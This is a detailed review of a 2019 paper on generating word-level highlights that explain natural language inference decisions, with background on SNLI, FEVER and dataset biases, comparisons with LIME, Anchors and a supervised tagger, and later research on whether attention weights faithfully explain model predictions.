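# Andreas Vlachos's work on token-level explanations for natural language inference

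## Entailment models, fact-checking and word highlights before 2019

In 2019 James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos of the University of Cambridge, with Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal of Amazon, published *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*. The paper compares ways of identifying the words that explain why a model judged one sentence to entail or contradict another. It also introduces a method that does this without training on examples in which people had marked those words. Many automatic fact-checking systems use models of this type to give the final verdict, so anyone relying on the verdict has reason to ask which words it is based on. The paper never mentions fact-checking, so this link is an inference from how such systems work.

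### Sentence pairs and fact verification

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In an example from the 2019 paper, the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" contradicts the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera". Much of the research of the period used the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 labelled pairs. Its builders showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

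The same four researchers had already built a large dataset for a related task, fact verification, which involves deciding whether retrieved evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then often altered, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and recorded the sentences that justified the label. The main difference from NLI is that the system has to find its own premise. The useful sentence may contain words that the claim lacks. For example, a sentence about Hawaii refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

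The FEVER baseline first finds the five Wikipedia pages closest to the claim in wording, then picks five sentences from them. An entailment model then compares those sentences with the claim. On the test set, the baseline gave the right label for 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. It gave both the right label and the right evidence for 31.87%.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition in which most of the 23 teams kept the same design, using document retrieval, sentence selection and NLI in that order. The winning team joined its selected sentences into one premise, treated the claim as the hypothesis, and scored 64.21% with evidence required. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) later described claim verification in general as a form of textual entailment,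 the older name for NLI.

Two results in the FEVER paper limit how far findings from NLI apply to fact verification. An entailment model trained on SNLI reached only 38.54% accuracy on FEVER claims even with the correct evidence supplied. The same architecture trained on FEVER reached between 80.82% and 88.00%, depending on how the researchers generated training evidence for the "not enough information" class. The tasks have the same form, but the SNLI model did not transfer well to FEVER. Thorne and colleagues also manually examined 961 of the FEVER baseline's errors. In 58% of them the search had found no correct evidence, and in 14% the evidence was suitable but the entailment model got it wrong. Highlighting words in the entailment step can help explain the entailment model's errors, but it does little to explain the search failures.

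### Correct labels without the premise

A high score on SNLI doesn't necessarily show that a model has compared the two sentences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, with the premises removed. If the labels could be predicted only by comparing the sentences, the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 69.00% against 34.28% for that baseline, and it beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

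The clues came from the way crowd workers write. Workers could quickly contradict a caption by adding a negation, or write something neutral by inventing a purpose or a detail. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, as was "sleeping", which conflicts with nearly any activity in a photo. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Both words appear in the example in SNLI's instructions, which probably prompted workers to use them.

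Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much full NLI models relied on such clues. They split the test set into pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. Three strong models scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the whole set but only 69.4% to 72.7% on the pairs the classifier got wrong. The lower scores are still far above chance, so the models were using the premise some of the time, but overall accuracy does not show when.

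FEVER had the same weakness. Its builders had noticed part of the problem, that annotators kept negating claims by simply adding "not", and had redesigned the interface to discourage this. In August 2019, Schuster, Shah and colleagues reported in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that a classifier given only the claim labelled 61.7% of FEVER claims correctly, against a baseline of 33.3%. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled "refuted".

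Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. For each pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact but kept the same label. They then swapped the evidence between the two pairs and added the results to the originals, so that every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. The verdict model from the leading shared-task system scored 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims but only 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop to bias in the training data. Bias probably explains most of it, but some of the new sentences are false in the real world (one says that Tim Roth is American), which could also mislead a model whose earlier training included Wikipedia.

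FEVER models could still benefit from evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% from the claim and evidence together. But these averages don't show a user whether a particular verdict came from the evidence or from a phrase such as "did not" in the claim.

The problem has persisted, and Rami Aly, Vlachos and others took steps to reduce such bias when they built *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset that adds tables to text. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found give-away patterns in hypotheses written by language models as well as in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words most indicative of contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

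### Explaining a decision by its words

If accuracy can't separate good reasons from bad ones, an obvious approach is to find the words behind each decision. NLI models take their input as tokens, which are individual words or punctuation marks. A token-level explanation, or highlight, is a subset of those tokens offered as the reason for a decision. For the children at the camera, "smiling" and "frowning" would be a sensible highlight. According to the 2019 paper, a developer can use a highlight to diagnose a model, and a system can show it to a user as a rationale.

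Black-box methods produce highlights by changing only the model's input and observing its output. For example, one can delete "frowning" and check whether the model still predicts "contradiction". White-box methods read or modify the inside of the model, and many rely on attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that set how much each token contributes to a later computation. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, multiplies each list by the token's weight, and adds up the results, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the sum. Guo and colleagues count highlighting evidence by attention among the standard ways to justify a fact-checking verdict, but by 2019 researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain a model's output.

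Researchers usually score highlights by comparing them with words that people marked. Precision is the share of the tokens selected by a method that people also marked, and recall is the share of the tokens people marked that the method also selected. Token-level F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Suppose people marked "smiling" and "frowning", and a method selected those two along with "camera" and "kids". Precision is 50%, recall is 100%, and F1 is about 67%.

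Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Agreement with human highlights is evidence of plausibility only, because people who mark words are recording why the label is right and can't see what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method should also work on a model's wrong answers, where a human account of the right answer doesn't help.

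The hypothesis-only results illustrate the distinction. If a model answers "contradiction" whenever it encounters "nobody", a faithful highlight would mark only that word, leave the premise unmarked, and get a poor F1. A highlight that marked the conflicting words in both sentences would score well but hide the model's reliance on "nobody".

### Human highlights in e-SNLI

The human highlights in the 2019 paper come from e-SNLI, an extension of SNLI by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). They mainly wanted explanations in ordinary sentences, and collected highlights to improve them. The 6,325 workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Each training pair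 got one explanation, and each validation or test pair got three.

The rules depended on the label:

| Label | What workers had to highlight |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only |

Camburu and colleagues imposed the neutral rule to stress that the relation runs only from premise to hypothesis, and to keep workers from mixing up the two sentences. The rule makes some sense, since the hypothesis usually adds something that makes the pair neutral, but it can exclude relevant words in the premise. In one pair, the premise has a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis has a mother playing with her daughter. The written explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother", but the worker could highlight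 only "daughter" and "mother". A method that also selected "woman" and "child" would lose precision.

Quality also varied by label. The team graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason or repeated the premise. These rates don't cover the highlights, although the same workers wrote the explanations and marked the highlights in one sitting.

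An experiment in the e-SNLI paper suggests why explanations looked like a promising way to check whether models rely on shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis predicted 66 of 100 test labels correctly, but a similar model trained to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone got about 7 of 100 right.

### Token labels from sentence labels

Collecting highlights for half a million pairs is expensive, and most tasks have none. Rei and Søgaard (2018) tried to do without them in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, the direct forerunner of the 2019 method. They trained a classifier to give a whole sentence a yes-or-no label, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, and then used its attention weights to label individual words. "Zero-shot" here means that the training data had no word labels.

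Rei and Søgaard's network computes a score for each token and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. It labels a token positive if this value is above 0.5. It also divides the values by their total to get the attention weights that combine the tokens into one representation of the sentence. Attention more often uses an exponential function, which puts most of the weight on a single word. Rei and Søgaard avoided it because a sentence may contain several relevant words or none.

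Sentence labels alone put little pressure on these values to behave like word labels, so the researchers added two constraints that hold without anyone marking a word. Not every token in a sentence is positive, and some token is positive only if the sentence is. With ãᵢ for the value of token i and y for the correct sentence label (0 or 1), training adds two penalties for each sentence:

- (min ãᵢ)², which pushes the lowest value towards 0
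- (max ãᵢ − y)², which pushes the highest value towards the sentence's own label

Both penalties get a small weight, 0.01, next to the main objective of classifying the sentence correctly.

Rei and Søgaard compared the result with a network that did train on word labels:

| Task | F1 from sentence labels only | F1 with word labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty cues in scientific papers | 73.26 | 79.08 |
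| Errors in learners' English essays | 28.27 | 34.76 |
| Positive phrases in tweets | 30.45 | 42.24 |
| Negative phrases in tweets | 19.23 | 37.02 |

The first row is impressive, but it is also the easiest case, because uncertainty cues are by definition the words that make a sentence uncertain, so the sentence and word labels correspond closely. Sentiment depends more on context. The model trained to detect positive tweets gave a high weight to "disappointing", presumably because the word is good evidence that a tweet is not positive, so high weights did not always mark positive words.

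The 2019 paper classes this approach as multiple instance learning, an older setting in which training items are grouped into bags and only the bags have labels. Maron and Lozano-Perez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, explain it with drug molecules. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and a chemist may know that it binds to a protein without knowing which shape binds. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item and negative otherwise. If the sentence is the bag and its tokens are the items, Rei and Søgaard's second penalty expresses this rule as a formula. Their first penalty is stricter than the standard definition, which allows every item in a bag to be positive.

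NLI fits the scheme less well because each label covers two bags, the premise and the hypothesis, there are three possible labels, and the label often depends on more than one word. For example, "frowning" in the hypothesis signals a contradiction only if the premise contains a word like "smiling".

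## The 2019 paper: method and results

Thorne worked on the 2019 paper as an intern at Amazon. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022), he thanks Vlachos, who supervised his doctorate, and Christodoulopoulos and Mittal, his mentors at Amazon. The paper appeared at NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, in Minneapolis in June 2019.

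Thorne and colleagues state in the abstract that nobody had yet tried to explain classifiers that work on pairs of sentences. That is too strong as worded, since Camburu and colleagues had trained NLI models to write explanations the year before. Unlike the 2019 method, though, those models learned from human-written explanations.

The paper gives two purposes for explanations, diagnosis for developers and a rationale for users, and these can conflict. Thorne and colleagues acknowledge that the words that mattered to a model may not be the ones users consider important. Their method tries to bring the two sets of words closer together, but their experiments measure only agreement with the human highlights in e-SNLI.

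### The entailment model

The model being explained is simple. It represents each word by a GloVe embedding, a list of numbers derived from how words occur together in a large body of text, and keeps these embeddings fixed during training. A single LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words, then processes the premise and hypothesis separately, so neither sentence affects how it encodes the other. After each word, the LSTM outputs a list of 200 numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the word and what came before it.

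The model first compares the two sentences in the attention step. A one-layer network transforms each hidden state into a vector, uᵢ for a premise token and vⱼ for a hypothesis token. The score for a pair of tokens is the inner product uᵢ·vⱼ, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. This part of the design comes from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), which used such scores to align words across sentences. In that paper's example, a model can infer "Bob is awake" from a sentence about a storm keeping Bob up if it matches "cannot sleep" with "awake".

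Parikh and colleagues used the whole table of scores and compared each token with the words it matched in the other sentence. The 2019 model uses only the last row and the last column. It scores each hypothesis token by comparing it with the premise's final hidden state, which the LSTM reaches after reading the entire premise, and scores each premise token against the hypothesis's final state. The score therefore reflects how well a token matches a summary of the other sentence, so the score for "frowning" does not show whether it matched "smiling" or "camera".

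The model then divides each score by the total for its sentence, so the attention weights in each sentence add up to one. A classifier takes the final hidden state of each sentence, multiplied by an attention weight, and outputs probabilities for the three labels. The version without extra penalties got about 81% of labels right. That is close to the 80.6% that Parikh and colleagues list for an earlier LSTM model that encodes the sentences separately, and below the 86.3% they list for their own basic model.

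As printed, the formula for the classifier's input includes only the weight of the last token in each sentence. The notation may just be loose, but if the code does the same, the other weights influence the label only through the total that the last token's score is divided by. The model would then learn little from the labels about which earlier words matter, which would limit how far these weights can count as its reasons.

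To produce a highlight, the method rescales each token's unnormalised score s with the tanh function, which maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. It then selects every token for which tanh(s) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. Tanh preserves the order of the scores, so this is equivalent to a cut-off on the scores themselves. The method can select any number of tokens, including none.

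Thorne and colleagues trained their models without human highlights, but used highlights from the development split of e-SNLI to select hyperparameters. They picked models with a high F1 on the hypothesis as long as label accuracy didn't suffer much. Anyone applying the method to a task without highlights would need another way to choose the threshold and the strength of the penalties.

### Three penalties on attention

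Nothing so far encourages the scores to resemble human highlights. Thorne and colleagues therefore treated the task as multiple instance learning and added three penalties (regularisers) to the training objective. They expected sparser attention, concentrated on fewer tokens, to be closer to what people mark. With aᵖ and aʰ for the normalised weights of the premise and hypothesis, the penalties for one pair are:

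- R₁ = H(aᵖ) + H(aʰ), where H(a) = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ
- R₂ = (max aᵖ − t)² + (max aʰ − 1)², where t is 0 for neutral pairs and 1 for all others
- R₃ = (min aᵖ)² + (min aʰ)²

R₁ is the entropy of the weights, so it penalises a model for spreading its attention evenly across tokens. R₂ is based on the assumption that an explanation needs at least one token from each sentence. It exempts neutral premises, because the e-SNLI workers could not highlight anything there. R₃ pushes the smallest weight towards zero, on the assumption that some token does not belong in the explanation. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus αR₁ + βR₂ + γR₃, summed over all pairs, where α, β and γ set the strength of each penalty.

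Take the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" with two invented sets of weights:

| Weights for "The", "kids", "are", "frowning" | Entropy (R₁) | R₂ term | R₃ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |

All three penalties favour the second set, and they would favour it just as much if the 0.75 were on "The", because they reward concentration on any token. Only the classification loss can indicate where to concentrate.

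R₂ and R₃ come from Rei and Søgaard, who applied them to values before normalisation, so several tokens in a sentence could each be close to 1. The 2019 paper applies them to weights that add up to one, so the R₂ term for a hypothesis reaches zero only if a single token has all the weight. If two words matter equally, each can have a weight of at most 0.5, and the term is then at least 0.25. That fits badly with human highlights, which often contain several words.

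A further problem is that R₂ pushes the largest weight in a neutral premise towards 0, which it cannot reach because the weights add up to one. The model gets closest by giving every token the same weight, which R₁ penalises. Neither penalty leads to the empty highlight that the e-SNLI rule requires, because the threshold applies to the scores before normalisation. Doubling every score in a sentence leaves R₁, R₂ and R₃ unchanged but can push more tokens over the threshold.

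### LIME, Anchors and a supervised tagger

The paper compares this white-box method with two black-box methods from the same research group. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by approximating the model's behaviour near that input. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. It limits the number of words in the explanation to keep it readable. A word's weight in the linear model shows how strongly its presence pushes the prediction towards or away from a class.

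LIME can expose shortcuts that make accuracy misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for words that are enough to determine the prediction. It keeps a set of words in place and replaces the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. If the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of these variations, the set is an anchor. For a film review containing "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad". The search builds candidate sets one word at a time and selects the anchor that applies to the most variations,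 which tends to be short.

Both methods were designed for a single text. Thorne and colleagues ran each twice per pair, once on the premise and once on the hypothesis, using the published code with default or recommended settings. LIME can therefore show that removing "frowning" from the hypothesis changes the label while the premise still contains "smiling", but not what happens when both words are removed.

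The final comparison is with a model that did train on human highlights. It has the same encoder and attention, and learns to predict the entailment label and the highlighted tokens together, with equal weight on the two tasks. A conditional random field (CRF) makes the token decisions. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) had combined an LSTM with a CRF to find names in text, where the right tag for a word depends on its neighbours. The CRF adds up a score for each token's tag and a score for each pair of adjacent tags, and chooses the sequence with the highest total. The tagger gives a sense of what training on highlights can achieve, but it predicts which words people would mark, and these need not be the words its own entailment label is based on.

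### Results

Thorne and colleagues scored all the methods on the e-SNLI test set. A token counted as highlighted if any of the pair's three annotators had marked it. The times are for one processor thread on a rented Amazon server.

| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, no penalties | 19.56 | 39.89 | 0.01 |
| Attention, all three penalties | 22.18 | 57.78 | not reported |
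| Anchors | 27.14 | 58.03 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.72 | 61.58 | 64 |
| Supervised tagger | 55.70 | 65.41 | 0.02 |

The penalties improved F1 on the hypothesis. R₁ alone raised it from 39.89 to 46.01, R₂ and R₃ together raised it to 51.00, and all three raised it to 57.78, almost level with Anchors. On the premise, R₁ alone lowered F1 to 16.12, R₂ and R₃ together left it almost unchanged at 19.13, and only the full combination raised it slightly. This difference may be partly due to the settings, which the researchers chose based on hypothesis scores.

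Most of the improvement on the hypothesis came from recall, which rose by 28.05 points while precision rose by 6.68. The method found more of the words people had marked largely because it selected more words. By a rough calculation from the published precision and recall, it selected about 26% of hypothesis tokens without the penalties and 42% with them. This increase is odd, since the penalties are meant to make attention sparser, but it is possible because they act on the normalised weights and the threshold does not.

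LIME did almost as well as the supervised tagger, even though it had no highlights to learn from. It is slow because it has to run the model many times. Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, report that LIME's code defaults to 5,000 runs, which would mean about 10,000 for a pair of sentences.

### Selecting every token

Highlighting every word explains nothing, so it is a useful baseline. The paper reports this baseline's precision, 18.5% for the premise and 35.2% for the hypothesis, but not its F1. The premise figure is lower partly because neutral pairs have no highlights there. Recall is 100% when every token is selected, so F1 can be calculated as 2 × 0.185 × 1 / (0.185 + 1), or about 31.2%, for the premise, and about 52.1% for the hypothesis.

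By this calculation, both attention methods and Anchors do worse on the premise than highlighting the whole sentence. On the hypothesis, highlighting the whole sentence scores 52.1. Attention without penalties also scores below this baseline, and the full method beats it by less than 6 points, which makes the full method's rise from 39.89 to 57.78 look much less impressive.

Part of the problem is F1, which can reward a method for selecting too many tokens. When Kim and colleagues later chose thresholds to maximise F1 on e-SNLI, recall reached 100% in two cases, so the best-scoring threshold in effect selected everything. Precision is more informative here, because picking tokens at random gives the same precision on average as selecting all of them. On the premise, attention with all three penalties had a precision of 19.23%, against 18.5% for random picks, so its highlights matched people's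 choices barely better than chance. On the hypothesis, it reached 53.38% against 35.2%, a moderate improvement.

Anchors looks better by this measure than by F1. Its premise precision was 42.06%, more than twice the chance level, but it found only 20.04% of the words that people marked. A method that searches for a short sufficient set will miss many of the words that three annotators marked between them. Thorne and colleagues instead interpret the low recall as a sign that Anchors was more in line with what the model attended to.

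### How the paper explains the results

Thorne and colleagues attribute the poor premise scores to the design of their model. Rei and Søgaard had found that this kind of training works best when the sentence label and the token labels are closely associated. In NLI the label depends on how the two sentences relate, but the model encodes them separately. Thorne and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come from comparing pairs of tokens, for example to recognise synonyms or a step from a specific term to a more general one. As future work, they propose adding explicit knowledge of how words in the two sentences relate in meaning.

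This explanation is plausible, and the model's structure supports it. The attention step scores every pair of tokens, but the model discards all the scores except those involving the last token of a sentence. The explanation doesn't fully account for the gap between the sentences, though, since the hypothesis tokens depend on the same encoding and their scores improved a great deal. The paper includes no experiment with a model that compares tokens directly, which would test the explanation.

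Despite its high score, the supervised tagger tended to mark common words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people", rather than the words that mattered in a particular pair. This tendency was stronger in the premise. Thorne and colleagues attribute it to the way SNLI was built, with three hypotheses written for each premise. They found that the premise and hypothesis shared all or part of the subject phrase in 60% of a sample of 250 pairs. Marking "man" in both sentences will often match the annotators' highlights, but it can't explain why one hypothesis about the man follows from the premise and another contradicts it. Most of the words the tagger tended to mark were also absent from published lists of words that correlate with the labels.

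The tagger's recall was low, at 40.98% on the premise and 54.79% on the hypothesis. A simpler explanation, which the paper does not discuss, may be that each training pair had highlights from one worker, while each test pair combined those of three. Even a tagger that perfectly imitated a typical worker would miss words that only the others had marked.

The paper concludes that attention-based explanations are less reliable than black-box ones, because LIME and Anchors had higher F1 scores. It cites a 2019 study by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace to support the view that attention "does not always correspond to other measures of feature importance". It also argues that an explicit training objective for explanations can help if a model has to produce them.

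F1 against human highlights measures plausibility, so a low score alone can't show that attention misrepresents the model. The comparison with LIME adds some evidence, because LIME and the plain attention method explained the same model. LIME selects words by their effect on the model's output, and in the premise it found many of the words people had marked. The output was apparently sensitive to those words, but the attention scores mostly didn't identify them.

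The paper describes attention as "orders of magnitude faster" than the black-box methods. Based on the times in the table, it is 1,000 times faster than Anchors and 6,400 times faster than LIME. The paper reports no time for the versions with penalties, but the penalties apply only during training and shouldn't slow the finished model. At these rates, explaining 10,000 pairs would take under two minutes with attention and more than seven days with LIME. The supervised tagger would need a little over three minutes and had the best scores, so the new method's speed matters mainly where nobody has collected enough highlights to train a tagger.

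## Tests of word highlights since 2019: agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

A faithful highlight of a biased model should get a low F1, so the poor premise scores that Thorne and colleagues reported for attention may be due to the model rather than the method. Perhaps the model mostly ignored the premise, and its attention weights correctly showed this.

The paper's own data suggest that the model did use the premise. The model was clearly more accurate than a classifier that never saw a premise, and LIME's results for the same model are more direct evidence. If the model had ignored the premise, removing premise words would not have changed its output, so LIME would have had no basis for ranking one word above another, and its premise precision would have been close to chance. It was 60.56%, against 19.96% for plain attention.

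These are averages, so the model may still have ignored the premise in some pairs. Scoring premise highlights separately on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and pairs it gets wrong could test this. A faithful method should highlight less of the premise when the model can classify the pair without it. Thorne and colleagues did not run this test.

### The dispute over attention

At the same conference, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their experiments covered text classification, question answering and SNLI. Their SNLI model, like the one in Vlachos's 2019 paper, weighted each premise word by comparing it with a summary of the whole hypothesis.

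For the first condition, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradient (how strongly a tiny change in a word's representation affects the output), and by how much the output changes when the word is left out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On SNLI, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.31 to 0.33, depending on the class. A τ of 0.32 means the two rankings put about 66% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The τ between attention and the leave-one-out measure was between 0.16 and 0.36.

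Much of the mismatch between attention weights and gradients seems to come from the encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word without its context, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two on SNLI rose to between 0.57 and 0.59. An LSTM's hidden state for a word also contains information about other words, so a high attention weight on that state does not necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

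For the second condition, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different weights that barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave almost the same output. Such alternatives were common across the datasets. The main exception was patients whom a model classed as diabetic from their hospital records. In these cases, shifting attention away from a few telling words did change the output, probably because those words determined the classification.

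Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model's attention weights come from components trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text. A film review has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights produces the same number. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

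Their stricter test was to train a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the new model (a) and the original (b). The first term penalises different predictions, the second rewards different attention, and λ sets the balance. Such models did exist. On film reviews, one scored an F1 of 0.906 against the original's 0.902, although its attention differed from the original by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Jain and Wallace had therefore exaggerated how easily attention can change, but their basic claim survived.

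Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They built a simple network that processes each word in isolation and forced it to use weights from elsewhere:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews, F1 | Diabetes records, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Original model's attention | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Second model's attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

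The original attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't make them faithful, because a word can be useful to a different network without having driven the original model's decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one.

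Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI to future work, but one of their checks would suit the 2019 model. They retrained each model with equal attention weights on all words, and on two news datasets F1 fell by less than one point. They dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If the 2019 classifier uses only the last token's weight, as its printed formula implies, it might not need its attention either.

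The most relevant evidence for NLI is the weak correlation on SNLI, which neither side disputed. Researchers later proposed many modified forms of attention, but according to *Order in the Court* (2021), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova questioned why the field cared about making attention faithful when other measures of word importance already existed.

### Removing and keeping words

A more direct test of a highlight is to remove what it marks and see whether the decision changes. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) did this inside the network by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to one, and rerunning the final classification step. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.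 This is partly because long documents contain repeated information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that encoded words in context, ranking by gradients beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, which fits what Jain and Wallace found. These were all text classification tasks with five or ten classes, so the results carry over to NLI only by analogy.

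In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into standard measures in ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets that include e-SNLI and FEVER. For an input x, a highlight h and the model's probability p for the label it predicted, the two measures are:

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without h), which is high if the model needed the highlighted words
- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(h alone), which is low if the highlighted words are enough

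Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 in the example of the smiling and frowning children. If removing "smiling" and "frowning" lowers the probability to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the model gives 0.8 with only those two words as input, sufficiency is 0.1. Neither calculation uses human highlights, so a highlight that marks only "nobody" can score very well if that is the word the model relies on.

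Also in 2020, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues compared explanation methods on e-SNLI and two sentiment datasets. Their criteria included agreement with people and faithfulness, which they measured by masking increasing shares of the words that a method ranked highest. Gradient-based methods did best overall. The 2019 paper tested no gradient-based method, so LIME's lead there now looks less general.

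Deletion tests have their own weaknesses. Removing "frowning" leaves "The kids are", which is unlike the sentences the model trained on, so the output may change because the sentence is broken. The tests also favour methods based on deletion. Kim and colleagues deleted words from 2,000 contradictory pairs in the order their method ranked them, and accuracy fell faster than with LIME or gradient-based rankings. But they had trained their method to predict which deletions would change the model's output, which gave it an advantage on this test.

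### Later scores on e-SNLI

Kim and colleagues wanted a method that was as sensitive to the model as LIME but required less computation. During training, their system tries 20 random deletions of text from each pair and finds the one that most reduces the probability of a given label. It then trains an extra output on the same network to mark the deleted words. The trained model needs only one run per pair, and training uses no human highlights.

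Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, took the opposite approach and trained attention directly on the e-SNLI explanations. They used BERT, a pretrained language model with many layers of attention, each containing several parallel sets of weights called heads. BERT bases its label on a marker at the start of the input, and in the last layer they supervised the attention from this marker to the words. The target d gives equal weight to every input word in the human explanation and zero to the others. Training adds the squared differences between the attention a and the target, Σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)², to the usual loss. Supervising three of the twelve heads worked best.

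| Method | Premise precision | Premise recall | Premise F1 | Hypothesis precision | Hypothesis recall | Hypothesis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT attention, not supervised | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 43.32 | 58.65 | 49.83 |
| BERT attention, supervised | 55.20 | 58.60 | 56.85 | 61.48 | 78.96 | 69.13 |
| LIME on BERT (Kim and colleagues) | 37.6 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 52.5 | 72.6 | 60.9 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 66.0 |

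The first row, which is relevant to the question about the 2019 model, shows that unsupervised BERT attention found almost none of the premise words that people marked. Yet the same model got 79.36% right on SNLI-hard, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, which it could hardly do without using the premise. Earlier layers mix information from the premise into other tokens, so in the last layer the marker can draw on the premise without attending to its words. Weak attention to a premise is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores it.

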